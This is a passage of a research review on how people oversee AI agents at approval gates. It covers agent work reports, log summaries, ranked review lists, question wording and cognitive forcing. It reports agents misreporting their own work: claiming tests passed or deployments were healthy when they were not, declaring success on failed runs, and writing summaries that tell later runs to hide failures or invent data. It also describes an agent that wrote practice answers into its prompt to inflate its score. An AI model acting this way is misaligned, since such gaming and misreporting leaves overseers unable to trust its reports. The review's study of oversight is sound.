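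The 35.3% therefore doesn't support a conclusion, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw none from it. The model's leniency suggests that the true share is higher. But the 99 claims were sampled from across the model's different verdicts and don't represent all claims, so they can't be used to correct the figure. The same model also placed about half of the claims used to measure omission, so its leniency would make omission look slightly lower than it is.

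*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection of sessions, but with people as the judges. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records that preceded them, and another checked the results. In 37% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or that went beyond what it established. Because this is a share of reports and the 35.3% is a share of claims, it can't confirm or refute the earlier figure.

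In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected, 69% overstated success. There was often real work behind them. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, and the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. Another reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check belonged to the previous version. A reviewer who asked whether the agent had really run the tests or the health check would have found that it had, and might have approved. (This set contains only errors that users noticed, so it may underrepresent subtler kinds.)

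More careful reports needn't be much longer. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported the successful test, named the stand-in and said that it hadn't checked startup in the real program.

### A summary by another model

If another model summarizes the log, the summary no longer depends on what the agent included in its own report. Xu and colleagues came close to testing this by having a model with access to the full record rewrite reports at about their original length. On this part of their data, the score rose from 67% to about 75%. Choosing the contents better therefore recovers some of the loss without taking more of the reader's time, but about a quarter of the answers were still missing. Telling the model to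 cover particular kinds of information worked no better than simply asking for a rewrite. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system in which several models compress a trace and write an analysis of it. Expert ratings of report quality improved by 9.7%, though a good rating doesn't show that a report includes the errors that matter.

Most other studies measure whether a model can find errors in a log, which it must do before it can write a useful summary. In *TRAIL* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 11% on 148 traces in which people had marked the errors. More recent models do much better on a related task. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those that human annotators had identified, and 79% of its flags were correct. When it was given a procedure based on the known types of error, it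 found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct, so the instructions matter a great deal. However, the same team defined the error types and annotated the reports, so the score might be lower with another team's annotations.

Models that read logs also tend to make particular mistakes, such as the leniency of the judge in the SWE-chat study. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges treated longer, more complex series of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which planted failures in the runs of research agents, found that judges had limited ability to assess reasoning, tool use and final reports.

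A model can add things to the record as well. Much of the evidence for this comes from compaction, in which the software replaces a long run's earlier history with a summary so that the agent can continue. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), much of the reasoning in such summaries has no source in what the tools returned, and an agent can't tell a plan the summariser made up from an established fact. A summary can also present old information as current. In a case from *CompactionRL* (2026), a summary gave an earlier database failure as the current state although a later test had succeeded, and the agent kept trying to repair a fault that no longer existed. The same mistake in an invoice summary could lead the reviewer to hold a payment over a discrepancy the agent had already resolved.

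### A summary by fixed code

A summary made by code that copies fields from the log won't contain an invented plan or wording meant to please the reader. In the "All tests pass" session, a few lines of code could have listed the commands that ran and shown that no test runner was among them. In the invoice run with the broken server, similar code could have displayed "delivery notes opened: 350 of 400", but someone would have had to think of including that count before the server broke.

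Errors start to appear when code has to interpret what it copies from a log. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. One rule labelled a result "verified" if the agent had repeated the same calculation. The rule agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, but most runs contained no check at all, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements the rule gave too much credit, for example when an agent was stuck in a loop and kept repeating a call.

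The rule also missed corrections, because agents sometimes replaced the calculator's wrong number with another one without comment or a second calculation. Depending on the model, agents did this in 10% to 85% of the cases where the researchers could tell what became of the wrong number. The programmer is only partly to blame, because two people who labelled runs without seeing the automatic labels also agreed with each other at a kappa of just 0.29. "Verified" may therefore be too vague a word for a field on a reviewer's screen.

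Even an exact copy can mislead if the code takes the wrong line. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a command kept only one line of a code checker's output, which gave the number of files checked and ended "No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Code can also discard a good result because it isn't in the expected place. In Adeniji and colleagues' chemistry tasks, one model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 runs. In 17 of those runs, it gave the correct value in a sentence, but the code didn't recognise it.

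Simple rules can be enough to shorten an agent's own memory. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that hiding older tool results by a fixed rule was as efficient as having a model summarise them. But the experiment didn't involve people deciding whether to approve an agent's work.

### Omission, honest error and deliberate misreporting

If an agent skips a check and its report doesn't mention this, that is an omission. If the agent reports that it made the check because it misread a result, that is an honest error. Misreporting is deliberate only if the agent had the correct information and wrote something else in order to mislead. A reviewer at a gate can see the same screen in all three cases, and often can't tell from the log which one occurred. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the agents that made the unsupported claims they studied may well have "believed" they had reached the state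 they described.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. About 23% involved inaccurate self-reporting by the agent, and nearly half of these had no cause visible in the log. The share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections as a whole became less frequent, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common in absolute terms.

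Agents claim success on failed runs often enough that a reviewer can't rely on them to report failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that these false claims accounted for 76% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to be finished after very little exploration. That pattern looks more like haste than an attempt to deceive.

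*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) also relays accounts from OpenAI that are harder to explain as mistakes. Some summaries that agents wrote for their own later use contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. The accounts don't include a rate, so they show that such text can occur, not that it is common. The paper's own experiment found milder problems: between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction that nobody had imposed, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a permission that nobody had given. The true rates may be higher, since only summaries selected by a rule were checked. Such inventions can be honest errors, but an invented permission is dangerous at an approval gate whatever its origin, because a reviewer who reads "finance has already cleared this supplier" may well stop looking.

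The remedy depends on whether a report is incomplete, mistaken or deliberately false. A fuller report can reduce omissions, and an independent test can expose an honest error. But an agent that misreports deliberately could also write a fuller report, and would have every reason to mention the tests. Catching deliberate misreporting requires evidence that the agent didn't write. Even the log contains the agent's comments inside its commands and files, so another model that summarises the log has to give more weight to what the tools returned than to what the agent wrote about it.

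## How the list is ranked and the question is worded

Even if every line of a summary is accurate, the agent has chosen which invoices to include. It scores each of the 400, sorts them by score and keeps the top 12. Fraud investigators work from similar lists. *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (Brant, 2021) describes the task as selecting a restricted number of cases for people with limited resources. One measure of success is precision at k, the share of the k selected cases that are fraudulent. It doesn't measure how much fraud remains among the other cases, and at an approval gate those cases go through.

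### What the cut-off hides

In another invoice run, again with invented numbers, ten of the 400 invoices are faulty, and eight of those are on the list. The reviewer marks each of the 12 listed invoices "pay" or "hold", and the company pays everything she doesn't hold, including all 388 unlisted invoices. If she recognises 75% of the faulty invoices on the list, she stops six of the ten. Even if she recognised all eight, she would miss the two ranked below the cut-off.

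The calculation is a product:

catch rate = share of faults on the list × catch rate on the list = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6

A longer list includes more of the faults, but the reviewer has more to read and may read all of it less carefully.

| Length of list | Faulty invoices on it | Share of these she recognises | Faulty invoices stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| 40 | 9 | 75% | 6.75 |
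| 40 | 9 | 60% | 5.4 |
| 400 | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Lengthening the list from 12 to 40 invoices helps only if she still recognises more than two thirds (0.6 / 0.9) of the faulty ones shown. If all 400 were shown, she would have to recognise 60% of the faulty ones to match the 12-invoice list.

Lengthening the list usually helps less and less, because a good ranking puts most of the errors near the top. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested review rankings on 26,710 judgements from the evaluation of language models. A learned risk ranking scored 13.7 with a review budget of 1% and 59.3 at 10%, but doubling the budget to 20% added only 16 more points.

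Code review provides some evidence that reviewers give each item less attention when a list is longer. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed several files. With each additional file, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% for ten more files. But comments are a poor measure of caught errors, since files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Bug rates were lowest in pull requests of around ten files and higher in smaller ones. These are correlations from people reviewing code, so a company can't use them to decide how long an agent's list should be.

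### Choosing a score

The invoice agent ranks by suspicion, but other scores can produce quite different lists. Here are four invented invoices.

| Invoice | Probability of a fault | Loss if paid | Probability × loss | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | €40 | €38 | 45 points |
| B | 10% | €1,000 | €100 | 40 points |
| C | 50% | €120 | €60 | 0 points |
| D | 2% | €4,000 | €80 | 48 points |

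If the list has room for only one invoice, ranking by probability selects A, ranking by size of loss selects D, and ranking by their product selects B. Ranking by uncertainty selects C, because the agent can't tell whether it is faulty.

Ranking by probability is best for finding as many faulty invoices as possible, however small they are. Ranking by size of loss guards against disasters but fills the list with large invoices that are mostly sound. Multiplying probability by size of loss gives the expected loss. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives an example with the same figures as invoice B. A €1,000 transfer with a 10% probability of fraud has an expected loss of €100, so it can be rational to block it at a cost of €10 even though it is probably legitimate. Ranking by uncertainty puts first the cases where the reviewer's judgement is most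 likely to change the decision, provided that the agent's confidence is justified. If the agent is confident that a faulty invoice is sound, that invoice ends up near the bottom under both the uncertainty and probability rankings.

Expected loss leaves out some costs. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fraudulent orders, calls multiplying an order's value by its fraud score "straightforward (but wrong)", because investigations cost money and annoy honest customers. A simplified version of its calculation for invoices is

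value of a check = pL − c − (1 − p)f

where p is the probability of a fault, L the loss, c the cost of the check and f the cost of delaying a sound invoice. If c is €10 and f is €60, B still comes first with €36, but D drops from second place to last with €11, because checking it would almost certainly delay a sound invoice.

This formula assumes that every check finds and fixes the error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) allow for errors that are hard to fix. Their score multiplies the risk of an error by how easily it can be corrected from the evidence and by its impact, then divides by the cost of review. They tested the score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was capacity to review 144.

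Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed. The new score left 60.0%, the minimum possible with 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers. After the repairs that the evidence allowed, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under ranking by risk, compared with 71.6% under the new score. However, the new score put every answer that distorted the scope of its evidence below the cut-off, because it rated such errors as hard to repair. The test involved no human reviewers and gave no credit for rejecting a wrong answer without correcting it. An invoice reviewer can hold a faulty payment without correcting it, so ease of repair matters less at her gate.

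When a list has a fixed length, only the order of the scores matters, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out. An agent that ranks by probability alone can therefore get its percentages wrong and still produce the right list if their order is correct. Ranking by expected loss is more sensitive to such errors. If the agent gave D a 5% probability instead of 2%, D would still come last by probability, but its expected loss would rise to €200 and put it first.

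A fixed length also means the reviewer gets 12 invoices whether the agent rates three or fifty as highly suspicious. If the list displayed the score of the first invoice below the cut-off, she would be able to see when highly suspicious invoices had been left out.

### A random sample from below the cut-off

Checking a random sample of the unlisted invoices can reveal faults that the score ranked too low to list. Lawyers use such samples when they search large collections of documents for evidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed part of a collection. In the invoice run, 2 of the 388 unlisted invoices are faulty, so elusion is about 0.5%.

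A small sample will probably miss both. If code adds 20 random unlisted invoices to the reviewer's screen, there is a 10% chance that they include at least one of the two. A 50% chance would take 114 invoices. Even if all 20 are sound, around 50 of the 388 could still be faulty (at 95% confidence). Samples in legal review are often much larger. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), the common phrase "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" means a random sample of 385, and ±2% means about 2,400. A small collection needs fewer, but *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) warns that a sample large enough for a good estimate may take a lot of time without saving any work.

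Sampling is better at revealing large failures. If the agent misread a price list and left 40 faulty invoices below the cut-off, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 89% of the time. Over 50 runs like the original one, the reviewer would see 1,000 unlisted invoices, about five of them faulty. That is enough to estimate roughly how many faults her lists leave out, although the estimate will be too low if she overlooks some of the five. Code should draw the sample, because an agent that chose it could repeat the mistakes in its ranking. Separate random audits of whole runs can reveal problems that no single invoice shows.

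### Position and preselected answers

The experiments on position and defaults come from code review and cookie banners. Applying them to an agent's approval gate is an inference.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a code change with five files. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped these two files for about half of the participants. One defect was a discount rule that skipped a membership level. Participants found it less often when its file came last (18 of 50) than when it came first (34 of 56), which is 64% lower odds. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run on into the wrong case. File position had no significant effect on whether participants found this defect (26 of 50 when the file came first, 24 of 56 when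 it came last).

Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. But over 70% said position hadn't affected whether they found the defects, so a company can't rely on reviewers to notice this problem. The difference may be smaller in everyday work, where Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7% of files in first position later received bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth.

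Ranking by suspicion puts the invoices the agent rates most suspicious at the top, where the reviewer is likely to be most attentive. But if the agent underrates a fault that still makes the list, it appears near the end, where she may read less carefully. A random order would spread her attention more evenly, but the most likely faults would get less of it.

Preselected answers also affect what people choose. In experiments reported in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that people chose it. (Doubling the odds raises a share of 20%, for example, to 33%.) Making "Agree" harder to choose had a somewhat larger effect, but people who faced this obstacle reported feeling slightly more in control.

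The default at the invoice gate also determines what happens when the reviewer doesn't recognise a fault. In the calculation above, the company pays a listed invoice unless she holds it, so it pays two of the eight faulty ones. If all 12 listed invoices start on "hold" instead, the company pays a faulty one only if she releases it, but the four sound ones also have to wait until she has dealt with them.

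### What the question asks for

The wording determines how much of the work the reviewer has to judge and what she can express in her answer.

| Type of question | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | "Hold these 12 and pay the rest?" | One click settles 388 invoices she hasn't seen |
| Decide item by item | "Pay or hold each of these 12?" | Patterns across several invoices are easy to miss |
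| Choose an alternative | "Which of these three hold lists should apply?" | All three may contain the same mistake |
| State what is wrong | "What could be wrong with this list?" | Answers take time, and someone has to act on them |
| Decide first | "Here are the invoice and the order. Pay or hold?", followed by the agent's verdict | She has to judge every item herself |

A question can also be too vague about what approval will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. This evidence concerns agents directly, but a collection of incidents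 can't show how often such prompts lead to harm. For the invoice gate, it suggests wording such as "Pay €310,000 to 96 suppliers now?" rather than "Run payment batch?"

Deciding item by item forces the reviewer to consider every entry, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. For example, two €4,900 invoices from the same supplier may each look fine when someone has split a €9,800 purchase to stay under a €5,000 limit. Grouping the list by supplier would make the split easier to spot.

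A refusal can also leave it unclear whether the reviewer is rejecting one action or an entire approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools distinguish between the two. If the reviewer holds an invoice because the agent matched it by supplier name alone, she may want the agent to stop matching invoices that way, and she could set a standing rule to that effect. In the experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants allowed or denied each action of a simulated assistant, while others set rules beforehand that the assistant followed automatically or used to decide when to ask.

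### Making the reviewer think before she answers

Asking a reviewer to state what is wrong or to decide first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision to make a person think about it. Other forms include checklists and compulsory waits. Designers adopted cognitive forcing partly because explanations alone often don't help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task.

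In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, participants had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

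| | Followed the AI | Right ingredient | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 51% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people with no AI still did much better. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple wait. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference (57% correct against 56%). It is therefore most useful where missing an error does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

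Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences weren't significant. People who liked or trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to which design catches errors. Forcing designs can also slow the review. A 30-second wait per invoice adds six minutes to a list of 12 and more than three hours to all 400.

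*AI Watchdog* also cites a later study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that study, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on material closer to what an agent's reviewer sees. Their 214 participants judged AI-written plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving final feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a critical step failed or changed, and the rest did both or neither.

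People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who considered a failed step, but neither group differed significantly from people with no forcing question. In the raw data, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, its odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower than those of the group with no forcing question. The paper concludes that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but these results don't establish that it is better than asking nothing. Participants rated both questions together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't make their feedback significantly more accurate.

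Changing the order of what the reviewer sees may be simpler than adding questions. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary of product reviews either before or after four of the reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative. On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. This was a shopping task, and reading four reviews takes far less time than reading an agent's log. But an invoice and its purchase order are short enough to show before the agent's verdict.

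The reviewer may not need to see the verdict while she decides. *Beyond AI advice* reports that accuracy is higher when a person and an AI judge independently and software combines their answers than when the person is given the AI's advice. At the invoice gate, she could judge the 12 invoices, mixed with a few random ones from below the cut-off, without seeing the agent's reasons. Code could then hold any invoice on which she and the agent disagree for a second look.

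## What reviewers catch with summaries and with fuller traces

The most direct test of whether a decision summary helps would give some reviewers the ranked list and others the raw log of the same run, then compare their catch rates and false refusal rates. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test at an approval gate. Researchers have compared other ways of displaying an agent's work, mostly on web searches and reasoning problems, and the results are not very encouraging.

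### Checking a run with a verbose trace

The pizza order with the missing item came from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Each of the 12 participants ran three web tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They had a detailed trace on screen and could edit the plan or take over the browser, so the results measure the person and the agent together.

| Task | Completed attempts | Ended wrong |
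|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Participants noticed the estimate in three of these attempts, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents have their own prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted her and the other because he happened to be watching at that moment. Both asked for the resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

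Most participants found the trace repetitive and hard to pick up again after working on something else. Several went straight to the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer looked unlikely. This can catch absurd results, but not an estimated ticket price, which looks just like a real one. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this defeated the point, but trusted it anyway.

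Ten of the twelve results were wrong, but that isn't a miss rate, because some failures happened when the agent couldn't do what the participant asked. The count also depends on what counts as wrong, since the aquarium charged different prices on different days and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation.

### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

The second study was closer to an approval gate for finished work. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, reviewed completed runs and said whether the answer was correct or whether they had too little information to confirm it. The researchers had prepared three kinds of summary by hand. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

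| Summary | What it contained | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Citations | A short justification with phrases linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and the choices the agent had made along the way | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

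The checklist did best, but this doesn't establish that it is the better design. Each type of summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the errors shown with the checklist may have been easier to spot. One was a claim that no gym near a New York park offered early classes, when three did. One of the errors shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome. The researchers also scored the summaries differently, accepting "insufficient information" for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries.

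The full trace appeared beside all three summaries. Participants turned to it eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so the trace may account for some of the checklist's success. Reviews with the checklist also took longer, averaging 525 seconds compared with about 390 for each of the others.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Judging the process can also expose errors. Another participant caught one by noticing that the agent, which was supposed to find hikes recommended by people with children, had never checked whether the hikes' reviewers had children.

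A list of steps can reveal a missing step, but it's a poor way to find one that the agent carried out badly. Suppose the invoice agent's flowchart reads "open purchase order, compare amounts, list differences". A careful clerk would follow those steps, but the flowchart would look the same if the agent had opened last year's purchase orders. A reviewer who agrees with the method therefore still knows very little about whether the 400 comparisons are correct.

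Supporting evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see a screenshot for every criterion they could think of. Others thought they had checked thoroughly but had missed relevant information, for example because they hadn't opened all the screenshots for a claim.

Removing the process from the summary caused a different problem. One participant said that in the checklist the "context is very torn apart", and another didn't know how to fit its separate items into a decision. The citations could put the agent's steps out of order, which frustrated a participant who wanted to find the earliest error, since everything after it would be unreliable.

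One clear attraction of the checklist was that it showed what the agent had failed to find. One participant ranked it first for this reason and thought the other two summaries sounded more confident than the agent's work justified. Participants also liked the list of assumptions. In the aquarium task, an entry such as "youth price estimated" would have revealed the most common fault, but only if whoever wrote the list had recognised the estimate as an assumption.

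On average, participants liked the original verbose trace least of the four displays, but it came first when the researchers asked eight participants which display would best support checking.

### Linking requirements and assumptions to the trace

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to keep the checklist's overview while connecting it to the process. The new display contained the whole trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant a requirement was met, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant it was contradicted.

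Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the plain trace and four with the new display. Two answers in each set were right and two were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks went with each. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Plain trace | Linked requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
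| Wrong answers refused | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers refused | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when refusing a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper gives overall accuracy and averages for each kind of judgement, and the second and third rows are calculated from those averages. With either display, reviewers caught 54% of the wrong answers and let eleven through, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false refusals.

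To describe the size of these differences, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values:

g = J × (average with new display − average with plain trace) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the two sets of values combined, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. When participants caught an error, they took 41 seconds less with the new display, and s was about 62 seconds. Dividing gives −0.67, which the correction brings to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, a large effect (g = 0.85). This higher confidence is a problem because a reviewer who feels unsure might ask a colleague.

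But g measures only the size of a difference in the sample, not its uncertainty. The 95% interval for the time saved when catching an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which is compatible with anything from a very large saving to a slight delay. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and it is the only one of the study's nine intervals that excludes zero. If the display had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one interval would exclude zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is therefore a reason to worry about this kind of display, but it has not been established.

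The catch rate is just as uncertain. With 13 errors caught out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. An experiment would need about 375 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%. Both calculations are optimistic because they treat every judgement as independent, although the same 12 people made all of them. A study of this size can uncover ways a display misleads people and might detect a very large improvement, but it can't show that two displays are equally good.

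Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have kept the better display from raising the catch rate. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so catch rates at a busy gate could be lower with both displays.

A more basic problem is that the researchers, who placed the ticks by hand, followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly treated as met got a green tick. A checklist built this way is still a self-report, with the omissions and false claims that self-reports contain. The researchers suggest the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence, and one participant complained that they made the system look 100% certain.

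A checklist item can even be ticked correctly when the answer is wrong. One task asked which of Apple's directors had not held a top executive post when they joined the board. The agent named only one of the three correct directors. A tick could correctly show that this person met the requirement, but it wouldn't reveal that two others were missing. Several participants worried that they could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

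Participants cited a reasonable process as grounds for accepting a result less often in this study than in the previous one, but the habit persisted. One participant applied it to the checklist too, accepting a result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions made sense to her. Participants also tended to check the parts where correctness was obvious, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere.

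### Summaries and full traces of a model's reasoning

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether people do better when they see more of an AI's reasoning. In the experiment, 559 people in the United States solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses in advance. They chose the problems so that the AI was right on five of the ten.

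One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and the third saw the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summary made no detectable difference to performance but raised trust in the AI. People with the full trace also trusted the AI more than those who saw only the answer, but they solved about 0.7 fewer problems. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of trace would improve performance.

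The comparison between the summary and answer-only groups is cleaner than any comparison with the full-trace group, because both used GPT-5. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so the full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored the same on the chosen problems, but they may write differently and make different kinds of mistakes. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the poor result more striking. Still, the experiment can't separate the effect of the trace's length from the effect of the model that wrote it.

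Participants' descriptions of how they worked may explain why the extra text didn't help. Of those who saw the full trace, 35% mainly took their answers from the AI, and 21% worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's. Of those who saw a summary, the figures were 28% and 29%. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one participant asked the AI to "dumb it down" and make it shorter.

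Participants were poor judges of their own performance. All three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems, the full-trace group the most. On a 100-point scale, people were only five to seven points more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. People who found the interaction interesting or exciting overestimated their scores more, even after the researchers accounted for trust in the AI. This is a correlation between questionnaire answers and scores, so it's weak evidence about what caused the overestimation.

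These were reasoning puzzles rather than approvals. A logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the trace could offer an argument but no new facts, whereas an agent's log may contain the only evidence that the agent skipped 50 delivery notes. The score out of ten also measures overall accuracy, not a catch rate. Still, the result does show that an explanation can make people trust an AI more without improving their decisions.

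### Finding a fact in a long run

Better organisation can help when people already know what they are looking for. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that sorts a run into separate views for the agent's activity, time spent, files written and terminal commands. It compared this interface with the standard dashboard of Hermes, an open-source agent. Both contained the same categories of information, but the dashboard left more of it inside the transcript.

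Eight participants each saw one run in AgentGUI and one in the dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. The runs had lasted between 19 and 40 minutes. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 for the dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. One participant's score of 50% lowered the dashboard average, which was about 84% for the other seven.

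All eight participants used both interfaces, so the researchers could calculate a difference for each person. If the interfaces were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of plus and minus signs would be equally likely. Only six of these would produce an average time difference at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.023). For accuracy, eight combinations would do so (p = 0.031). A sample this small can therefore provide some evidence if nearly everyone shifts in the same direction, but it provides little evidence about people unlike the participants.

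The more serious limitation for approval gates is that the researchers supplied the questions and guidance on where to find the relevant information, while a reviewer has to think of the questions herself. In one run, the agent was supposed to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It wrote the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. Somebody could correctly report how long this run took and which files it produced without realising that its practice score was worthless.

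*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to help people discover what deserves attention. The system displays a long research run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out, and links each decision to the papers, experiments and reports that came from it. In the paper's example, an agent runs 46 experiments overnight and adopts a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. A person reading only the findings wouldn't know the rule existed.

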